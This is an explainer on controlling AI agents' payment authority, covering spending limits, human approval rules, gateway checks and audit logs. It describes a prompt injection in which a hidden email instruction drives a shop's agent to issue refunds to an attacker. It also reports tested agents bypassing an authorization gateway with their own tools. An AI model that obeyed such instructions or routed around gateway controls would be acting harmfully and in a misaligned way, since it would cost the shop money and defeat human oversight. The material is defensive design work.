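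The study covered 86 cases across the four protocols. Of these, 46 reproduced known problems or served to calibrate the method, and the other 40 were new findings. Working attacks or other executable tests confirmed ten representative findings, so not every finding is an attack on a running system. The models cover only what the protocols' documents and code support.

With standing authority, the second line of the statement has to change. The gateway needs an earlier grant that is still in force, has limits that cover this refund, and has enough of its total left. The amount left depends on every other payment made under the grant, so nobody can check it from one request alone.

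### When nobody enforces part of a mandate

A limit has no effect unless a party that can stop the payment checks it. On a card payment, the card's issuer can check the merchant, the amount and the expiry date before any money moves. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines payments in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value. The program that controls the token has no information about the mandate and enforces only the fields that the user's wallet signed. The paper calls the difference between the mandate and what the program enforces the authority gap.

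One study compared 12 ways of authorizing a payment against nine kinds of violation, such as paying the wrong recipient, exceeding the total or paying after the expiry date. All 31,800 trials on local copies of real contract code matched the study's predictions. In the most common arrangement for agents, the signature fixes the recipient, the amount and the time limit, but not the order or the company that may submit the payment. Anyone with a copy could have submitted 98.7% of the 26,653 authorizations sampled from a public blockchain.

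A stranger with a copy of the signed data couldn't send the money elsewhere, but the payment might settle when the user didn't expect it, or someone might claim it for another order at the same price. Including a hash of the mandate's terms in the signed data stops anyone from claiming the payment for another order. Restricting who may submit the payment strengthens enforcement, but it usually requires an extra smart contract between the user and the merchant. The wallet then shows that contract as the recipient, which tells the user less about the payment.

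The study covers only single payments of an exact amount and excludes spending caps, recurring payments and refunds, but one of its examples is relevant to caps. A mandate for one payment of ten tokens differs from an allowance of ten tokens because the allowance also permits two payments of five, which the user did not agree to.

### Five wrong refunds within the limits

Suppose Maria's shop adopts the limits of £50 per refund and £200 a day. The next morning, before anyone has asked for a refund, the agent reads another email with a hidden instruction.

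If the instruction is for a £400 refund, as in request B, the gateway refuses it because it exceeds £50. If the instruction is for five refunds of £40 to the attacker's account, the gateway allows all five, which takes the day's total from zero to the £200 limit. It then refuses all refunds for the rest of the day, including Maria's genuine ones, which may be how the shop notices.

The limits have reduced the loss from £400 to £200. But an attacker who takes £200 every day for a month before anyone notices gets £6,000. An attacker can also take £200 just before midnight and another £200 just after. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent that.

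Additional rules help more than a lower amount does:

| Rules | One £400 refund to another account | Five £40 refunds to another account | Five £40 refunds to the original cards, on the wrong orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refunds:issue` only | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| £50 each, £200 a day | Refused | Pass | Pass |
| The same, to original cards only | Refused | Refused | Pass |
| The same, with Maria's approval for each | Refused | Refused | Pass only if Maria approves them |

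Under the third row, the agent can still pay customers who shouldn't get money, but an outsider can no longer profit unless they have placed an order.

The shop could also limit the number of refunds. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of limit for a batch of payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved a replacement recipient for each payment, but allows at most one recipient to change. The correct plan changes the recipient of the 12-unit payment. A hijacked agent holds valid permission for every alternative, and the payment service can't yet verify which plan is correct.

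A limit on the total paid to replacement recipients must be at least 12 units, or the correct plan would fail. But the three replacements of 4 units also total 12, so the agent can pay 12 units to the old recipient and 12 to the three wrong replacements, sending all 24 to the wrong people. If the limit is instead one replacement, the agent can send 12 units to the old recipient but only 4 to a wrong replacement, for a loss of 16.

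Zheng and colleagues prove that under these conditions, no rule can reduce the loss below 16 without blocking a plan the payer approved. The agent could carry out a different approved plan, and the payment service couldn't tell the difference. If the service can verify the correct plan before paying, the loss falls to zero.

The saving of a third is the largest possible for a batch of four with one change allowed. The limit on the number of changes reduced the worst loss by between 10% and 17% in tests with payment amounts adapted from two datasets and a quarter of the payments open to change, and by under 3% in another test. It saves nothing when all the payments are equal, so it wouldn't help against five refunds of £40. But a shop whose refunds range from £2 to £50 could use both limits, because a daily allowance of £200 that permits five refunds of £40 also permits a hundred of £2, which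 no clerk would normally issue.

### Keeping the total in one place

A limit on each refund is easy to enforce because the gateway can check it from the request. For a daily limit, the gateway needs a single copy of a running total.

Suppose the shop runs two gateway servers, and each keeps its own total. The agent can get £200 through each server, or £400 altogether. Maria's agents can also exceed her limit if the shop gives each of the three £200 when it meant her to have £200 in all. The shop should therefore keep a single total for Maria's grant. If it kept a separate total for each token, an agent could get another £200 by renewing its token.

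Two £40 requests that arrive together when £160 has gone could still both pass, so the shop has to check the limit and claim the money in one atomic step, as it does when it marks an approval as used:

```sql
UPDATE daily_totals
SET claimed = claimed + 40.00
WHERE grant_id = 'maria-refunds'
  AND day = '2026-12-02'
  AND claimed + 40.00 <= 200.00;
```

If no row changes, there isn't enough left. The shop subtracts the £40 again when a payment definitely fails, but the £40 stays claimed while the result is unknown.

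*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment system built around this step. It is a white paper from ChainIT about its own architecture, so it shows how the parts could fit together but isn't independent evidence that they work. An organization keeps a versioned record of who may act and within what limits. A person with authority under that record can grant a narrower part of it to an agent, for a stated purpose, period and set of recipients. Before each payment, the system checks the current record and reserves the amount. It issues a credential only after both steps, and the credential works once, for that exact transaction.

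The record of the grant is permanent, but the system checks whether the grant is still valid each time the agent uses it. This matters because Maria may change jobs while her agent's authority is still on record. Blackburn and colleagues point out that none of these problems is unique to AI. A finance director can act on authority that the company has since changed, and two ordinary payments can use up the same budget.

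AP2 is less definite about the total. Its budget rule requires someone to track spending under a mandate but doesn't say who. If a mandate allowed two cards from different credential providers, each provider might see only its own payments, and the agent could spend £400 on a £200 budget. AP2 does require the agent's ordinary code to prevent the language model from signing overlapping mandates. This protects against a hijacked model if the model can't get around the code. If an attacker controls the whole agent program, the other companies have to catch the overlap, which AP2 permits but doesn't require them to reject.

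### When to ask for fresh approval

A simple calculation helps to show when a prompt is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability that a refund is wrong, *c* the probability that Maria would notice, *L* the loss if she didn't, and *t* the cost of her time. Asking her is worthwhile when

```
p × c × L > t
```

Suppose that one in a thousand refunds to original cards is wrong, that a typical one is £40, and that a prompt takes 20 seconds of Maria's time at £15 an hour. Each prompt costs about 8p. Even if Maria noticed every mistake, a prompt would save only 4p on average. If she noticed mistakes at the testers' rate of 13.6%, it would save about half a penny.

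Now suppose the refund is £400 to an unfamiliar account, and that one in twenty such refunds is wrong. At the same 13.6%, a prompt saves an average of £2.72, more than thirty times its cost. The probabilities are invented, and a real shop would need to estimate them from its own records.

*L* depends on the size of the action and on whether it can be reversed, because money that the shop can recover isn't fully lost. A new recipient raises *p*, since most thefts require sending money somewhere it hasn't gone before. Frequency is a reason not to ask, because each prompt takes time and a long series of them lowers *c* for the prompts that matter.

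| Ground | Favours standing authority | Favours fresh approval |
|---|---|---|
| Size | £40 | £400 |
| Reversibility | Store credit that the shop can cancel | A bank transfer |
| Recipient | The card that paid | An account the shop hasn't used before |
| Frequency | Sixty a day | A few a month |

Blackburn and colleagues use similar grounds. Their agent acts alone within its limits, but a person must approve the exact transaction with a biometric check if the payee is new, the destination has changed, the amount is higher or the payment method is irreversible.

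The calculation treats *p* as fixed, but an attacker who learns that the shop asks about refunds above £50 will request £49. Standing authority therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each action. The shop can base the total on how much it could afford to lose before somebody checks the log. If a manager reviews refunds every evening, £200 a day may be fine. If nobody looks until the end of the month, the same limit puts about £6,000 at risk.

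The grounds sometimes conflict, as with emails to customers, which are frequent but irreversible. Maria won't read a hundred drafts a day carefully, but unlimited standing authority would let a hijacked agent send customers' addresses to strangers. The shop would do better to narrow what the agent can send without asking. It could allow only emails that use a fixed template and go to the address on the order, and have Maria approve the few that need an attachment or a new recipient.

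## What a delegation-aware gateway has to do

A delegation-aware gateway needs to be able to ask a person to approve a request, as well as allow or refuse it. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, the person's approval can permit a sensitive operation or extend the agent's existing authority.

Maria's shop can combine standing authority with approvals. For example, its policy could let her agent refund up to £50 at a time and £200 a day to the card used for the purchase. Other refunds up to £1,000 would need her approval, and the gateway would refuse anything larger.

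### The checks in order

In this pseudocode, `or refuse` means the gateway records why the check failed and stops. A refusal inside the transaction undoes the whole transaction.

```
handle(request):
  agent  = verify_workload(request)                  or refuse
  grant  = verify_delegation(request, agent)         or refuse
  action = standardize(request)                      or refuse
  digest = SHA-256(action)

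  decision = policy(agent, grant, action)     # ALLOW, ASK or REFUSE
  if decision is REFUSE: refuse

  if request includes an approval:
      approval = load(request.approval_id)           or refuse
      verify_approval(approval, digest, grant.person)  or refuse
      key = approval.id
  else if decision is ASK:
      return ask(grant.person, action, digest)
  else:
      approval = none
      key = SHA-256(grant.id || digest)

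  if key is in the record: return its stored result

  in one transaction:
      confirm the grant is live and the order unchanged  or refuse
      if approval: mark it as used                       or refuse
      else: claim the amount from the grant's total      or refuse
      queue the action under key
      record the decision and the evidence for it

  result = send(action, key)
  record(key, result)
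  return result
```

The gateway checks the policy before requesting approval, so it never asks Maria about a refund the shop would refuse anyway. It assesses, hashes and sends the same standardized `action`, so the refund service can't interpret the agent's original text differently than the gateway did.

A refund under the grant has no approval identifier, so the gateway needs another way to prevent a second payment after a timeout. It makes a key from the grant and the digest, and the database accepts each key only once. If the agent repeats the £40 refund on order 1183, it gets the first result back. This check also blocks a second £40 refund that the shop does owe the customer, but Maria can issue it herself on the refund page.

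Each check relies on somebody's evidence, and the shop needs to decide in advance what happens when the check can't run.

| Check | Who issues the evidence | What the shop has to trust | If the check can't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | The identity server | That server and the agent's host | Refuse |
| Delegation | The authorization server | That server and its record of Maria's consent | Refuse |
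| Description of the action | The gateway, from the request | The code that reads the request | Refuse |
| Policy | The managers who write the rules | Everyone who can edit the rules | Refuse, or use a recent copy of the rules |
| Approval | Maria's phone or security key | Her device, its enrolment and the page that shows the refund | Hold the refund |
| Limit | The grant and the running total | The database with the total | Hold the refund, or ask Maria |
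| Single use | The store of used approvals and keys | That store | Hold the refund |
| Record | The gateway | Whoever runs the log | Hold the refund |

*What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from an authorization vendor, asks whether a system should halt critical work when its policy engine is down or carry on and accept the risk. The shop should halt refunds during such an outage, because a late refund does less harm than a stolen one, but it could reasonably let agents keep looking up delivery dates.

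### Requests A and B

| Step | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Valid | Valid |
| Delegation | Maria, through her agent | Maria, through her agent |
| Description | £40 to the card that paid | £400 to account 7731 |
| Policy | Allow | Ask |
| Approval | Not required | Maria sees £400 and the account, and refuses |
| Execution | The gateway claims £40 and pays once | None |
| Record | Allowed under policy | Refused by Maria |

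At the policy step, the gateway treats the two requests differently because of their amounts and destinations. It still has no evidence that Maria wanted request A, and it would also have allowed a £40 refund to the original card for the wrong order. The shop can fix this by changing the policy to ask about every refund, but this means many more prompts. If Maria approves the £400 refund out of habit, the gateway will allow it.

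### What happens out of the gateway's reach

A gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a research gateway tested with two agent programs that still had their own tools for running commands, editing files and using the web. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without contacting the gateway.

Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. A checking program can warn when an agent has tools that overlap with the gateway's. The operator can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Or the gateway can keep all the credentials, so an agent that bypasses it has nothing to log in with. Maria's shop should also make the refund service accept connections only from the gateway. The shop needs to find and delete old keys too, since NIST warns that an agent may use orphaned credentials to gain more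 privileges.

An agent working in Maria's logged-in browser is harder to handle because its requests go through the gateway but look like hers. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes a 1Password product that fills in a password for Anthropic's Claude after the user approves with a biometric. According to 1Password, the model never sees the password, and its access ends with the task. This protects the password, but during the task the website still receives requests from an ordinary signed-in session. The website's log therefore has the same gap as with impersonation, which FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* also warns about.

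A browser session doesn't have an `act` claim, so the shop can't fix this by looking for one. It can attach the approval requirement to the action instead. If every refund to a new account needs a passkey signature from a separate device, then request B needs one whether it comes from an agent, a browser or Maria herself. Clerks who never use agents would have to complete the extra step too.

Some effects depend on decisions inside the service. If an agent calls a tool named `resolve_complaint` with only the order number, and the program behind the tool then sets the payment at £400, the gateway in front of the tool has no amount to check. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling them, and an MCP server often makes further API calls. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance*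 describes a gateway that, according to Traefik, enforces rules on both the agent's call to the tool and the tool's call to the API behind it. The gateway could check the £400 on the second call, but Traefik still leaves the correctness of the transaction to the backend.

Finally, an attacker may take over the gateway. Kodathala states that a fully compromised gateway host defeats aiAuthZ. In Maria's shop, the damage depends on what the refund service checks for itself. If it accepts any request from the gateway, the attacker can pay any amount to anyone. If it verifies Maria's passkey signature before a large refund, the attacker can't forge that signature but can still issue small refunds under the grant, up to whatever total the refund service enforces.

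### One gateway or a policy engine in every service

A policy engine is a program that uses written rules to determine whether a caller may do something. A company can consult one at the gateway or put one in each service, and there are good arguments for both.

Zuplo sells API gateways, and its *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* argues that limited privileges, separate identities, a way to shut an agent off and an audit trail all belong at the gateway, where the agent reaches a tool or an API. With one gateway, an organisation has one set of rules to maintain and one place to cut off an agent.

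*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* argues that a workflow needs a separate decision at each trust boundary, since permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to send it to anyone. A refund service with its own policy engine can also stop calls that bypass the gateway, and it can use facts the gateway may not have, such as how much of the order the shop has already refunded.

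The difficulty is keeping many engines consistent. If the shop lowers the refund limit to £30 and one service still has yesterday's rules, it will keep allowing £50. Distance also adds delay. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for a decision made on the gateway itself, and cites a median of 53 milliseconds for a rival system that consults a registry in the cloud. A 53-millisecond delay would be unnoticeable on one refund, but an agent that made 300 calls would spend about 16 seconds waiting for permission.

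For refunds, the shop should probably split the work between the gateway and the refund service. The gateway can identify the agent, check the delegation and contact Maria, because every service would otherwise have to repeat these steps. The refund service should verify her signature and run the final transaction, since it holds the order and can check and change it in one step. AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation interface for querying a policy engine, would let both apply the same rules.

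### What an outsider needs from the record

Suppose Maria had approved a £400 refund and later denied it. An auditor who doesn't trust the shop would need:

- the full description of the refund, to recompute the digest
- Maria's signature, with the client data and authenticator data that it covers
- her public key, and evidence of how and when the shop linked it to her
- the text that her screen displayed
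- the grant, the agent's workload identity and the version of the policy
- the times of the approval, the check and the payment, and the provider's reply

The auditor can verify the signature independently but has to rely on the shop for most other facts, including the link between the key and Maria. A refund under the grant, such as request A, has no signature of its own. The shop can show that the refund fell within the limits and, if Maria signed them, that she agreed to them.

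In *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, Kotz reports a similar request from two industry coalitions. They want auditable records of identity, the terms of the delegation and the context of the transaction, and they want those records to clearly separate what a person intended from what an agent did.

An ordinary log is a file, and an administrator who can write to it can usually change it. A hash chain makes changes detectable. Each entry includes a hash that depends on the one before:

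```
hash(n) = SHA-256(hash(n-1) || n || entry(n))
```

If someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash causes a mismatch at entry 51. But an administrator who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 50 onwards. Signing the log doesn't prevent this if the same administrator has the signing key.

An independent witness can detect changes to existing log entries. The shop regularly sends the witness a checkpoint, which contains the number of entries and a hash that commits to all of them. The witness keeps the checkpoint and accepts a later one only with proof that the new log extends the old. It never receives the entries. If the shop deletes the entry for request B after the witness has accepted a checkpoint that covers it, the shop can't produce that proof. With a checkpoint every five minutes, an administrator could still rewrite up to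 five minutes of entries. The witness also can't detect an entry that was false from the start.

A signed receipt records one decision, and somebody outside the system can keep it. If Maria has a receipt for the £40 refund, she can still produce it after the shop has deleted its log, but it doesn't show whether the shop also made a second refund. An auditor would need the witnessed log to check that.

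| Record | Someone edits one entry | The operator rewrites the whole log | Shows an outsider that Maria approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | May go unnoticed | May go unnoticed | No |
| Hash chain | Detectable | Undetectable without an outside copy of the latest hash | No |
| Hash chain with a witness | Detectable | Detectable up to the last checkpoint | No |
| Maria's passkey signature on the refund | Detectable | The operator can delete it but not forge it | Yes, if her enrolment and the display were sound |

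aiAuthZ's receipts show why the type of signature matters. Each is a QR code containing an HMAC, a tag computed from a message and a secret key that the sender and the recipient share. Kodathala chose a QR code because people forward and screenshot receipts. Over 25 trials in each of eight conditions, including compression, resizing and cropping, 94% of the codes still verified, and none of 25 forgeries made with the wrong key did. An ordinary digital signature on the image file failed as soon as anything altered the file.

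However, the gateway also has the secret key, so it could create a valid tag for something Maria never sent. Kodathala acknowledges that the tag therefore proves nothing to an outsider who distrusts the operator, and suggests giving users private keys where this matters. The tag covers the user's message but not the API call that followed, so a receipt for "refund £40 on order 1183" would still be valid if the agent had refunded £400.

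Permanent records can conflict with a customer's right to have personal data deleted. aiAuthZ keeps each message encrypted and puts only its hash in the chain. To delete a customer's details, the operator erases the encrypted text and leaves the hash, so the chain still verifies.

### Three gateways

Traefik Labs planned to make its Sovereign Trust Plane generally available by 30 September 2026. The company describes three functions. "Delegate" uses ID-JAG to obtain a token that identifies both the person and the agent, and can give the agent fewer rights than the person. "Authorize" sends each request to the customer's policy engine through AuthZEN. "Prove" commits fingerprints of the gateway's logs to a transparency log that independent witnesses can check. Traefik says it has tested the token exchange with two identity products and enforcement with two policy engines. The recorded approvals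 are the gateway's decisions to let requests through, but a reader of the log could easily mistake them for approvals by a person.

According to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, HYPR's AgentPass has an agent's human supervisor approve sensitive operations with a passkey. Buyers should ask whether the passkey signs the details of the operation or just a login challenge. HYPR says that each agent starts with no permissions and can use only the tools that its supervisor's role allows. The gateway keeps the company's credentials and gives the agent short-lived tokens for particular tools. AgentPass can route and block coding agents' traffic on macOS, but on Windows 11 it mainly reports what they do.

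In aiAuthZ, each message a user sends carries an HMAC, a single-use number and a timestamp. Every tool call must reference the latest verified message in the session. The gateway applies rules for the user's role and for details such as recipients and file paths, and it limits how often the agent can use each tool.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios. The models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of them, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala accepts that this was close to inevitable, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and the tests treated the attacker as a different user. The useful finding is that the protection didn't depend on the choice of model.

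Request B differs because the hidden instruction runs under Maria's own authority. Her agent would cite her genuine message about the £40 refund, and the identity check would pass. Kodathala says that only the rules on details and rates restrict this kind of attack. In a test closer to this case, which used simulated bank accounts, two models made a total of seven calls that served the attacker. The gateway blocked all seven because the accounts weren't on a list of known payees, though no attack had succeeded without the gateway either. The list also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. A gateway that could ask the user might have let that payment through.

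In another comparison, Kodathala rebuilt simplified versions of two other designs and tested them alongside aiAuthZ on nine cases from real agent incidents. aiAuthZ blocked all nine, rules that checked request details but not user identity blocked four, and delegation tokens alone blocked none. The last result is a little unfair, since the designers of such tokens expect people to combine them with a policy engine, but it shows that a gateway has to check more than the token.

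| Check | Traefik, by its own account | HYPR, by its own account | aiAuthZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the software | Agent named in the token | Agent linked to a supervisor | Service token for the agent program |
| Identifies the person | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a signed message |
| Checks the action's details | As far as the customer's policy does | Limits which tools the agent can use | Recipients, paths, web addresses and sizes |
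| Asks a person about one action | Not among its three functions | Yes, for sensitive operations | No |
| Executes once | Left to the backend | Not described | No, a repeated call only counts towards a rate limit |
| Protects the record | Transparency log and witnesses | Not described | Hash chain and receipts |

Proof's x401 could supply the missing approval to a gateway like Traefik's. The service that receives a request can require evidence of approval, and the user then reviews the action and authorizes it with a biometric. Proof says that a hardware-protected key signs the approved terms together with the person's verified identity, and that the service can check the signed result on its own. But the agent presents the action to the user, so the service's operator would need to know whether the agent can change the wording.

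### What official bodies ask for

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, opened its project in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper consists mostly of questions, including how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how to link an agent's actions back to human authorization in a way that nobody can later deny. It lists OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP among the standards under consideration. Its initial scope excluded agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would have covered Maria's agent but not a customer's.

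Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the centre received about 650 emails in response, most with dozens of pages attached. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said that respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or start afresh, and that more of them favoured adapting. The centre has since published a summary of the comments and decided to cover consumer uses as well.

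In October the project set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. People should be involved when the stakes are higher. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it plans a practice guide with working examples.

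The tenets fit the procedure above fairly well and don't require a person to approve every action. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions as one way to reduce approval fatigue.

Six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. Zuplo quotes its advice to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed." A token that permits all refunds until ten o'clock falls well short of that, while one that permits only a £40 refund to a particular card comes close. The guidance also tells organizations to replace static, long-lived credentials. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires* describes a scenario from the guidance in which a system checks an agent's entitlements only at startup, which lets an attacker exploit outdated permissions. Zuplo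 notes that neither this guidance nor NIST's project binds most companies, but expects customers to start asking for the same controls in their security reviews.

### How agents authenticate in practice

NIST says that people share passwords with agents and also use long-lived API keys and tokens, which are often the fastest way to get an agent working. People frequently leave these keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many developers also run agents under their own accounts on their own computers. NIST bases these findings on public comments and conversations with the industry, and gives no percentages.

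The available survey figures cover control of agents rather than authentication. Zuplo cites a Kiteworks finding that 63% of organizations can't enforce limits on what their agents may be used for, 60% can't quickly shut down an agent that misbehaves, and 55% can't isolate AI systems from the wider network. Kiteworks sells security products of this kind, so the numbers deserve some caution.

A shop whose agents all share one API key can't start with signed approvals, because an agent with the key could call the refund service directly. The shop should first move the key to the gateway and give each agent its own identity. It could then require Maria's approval for refunds to new accounts, which would already stop request B. The witnessed log can wait until somebody outside the shop needs to rely on it.
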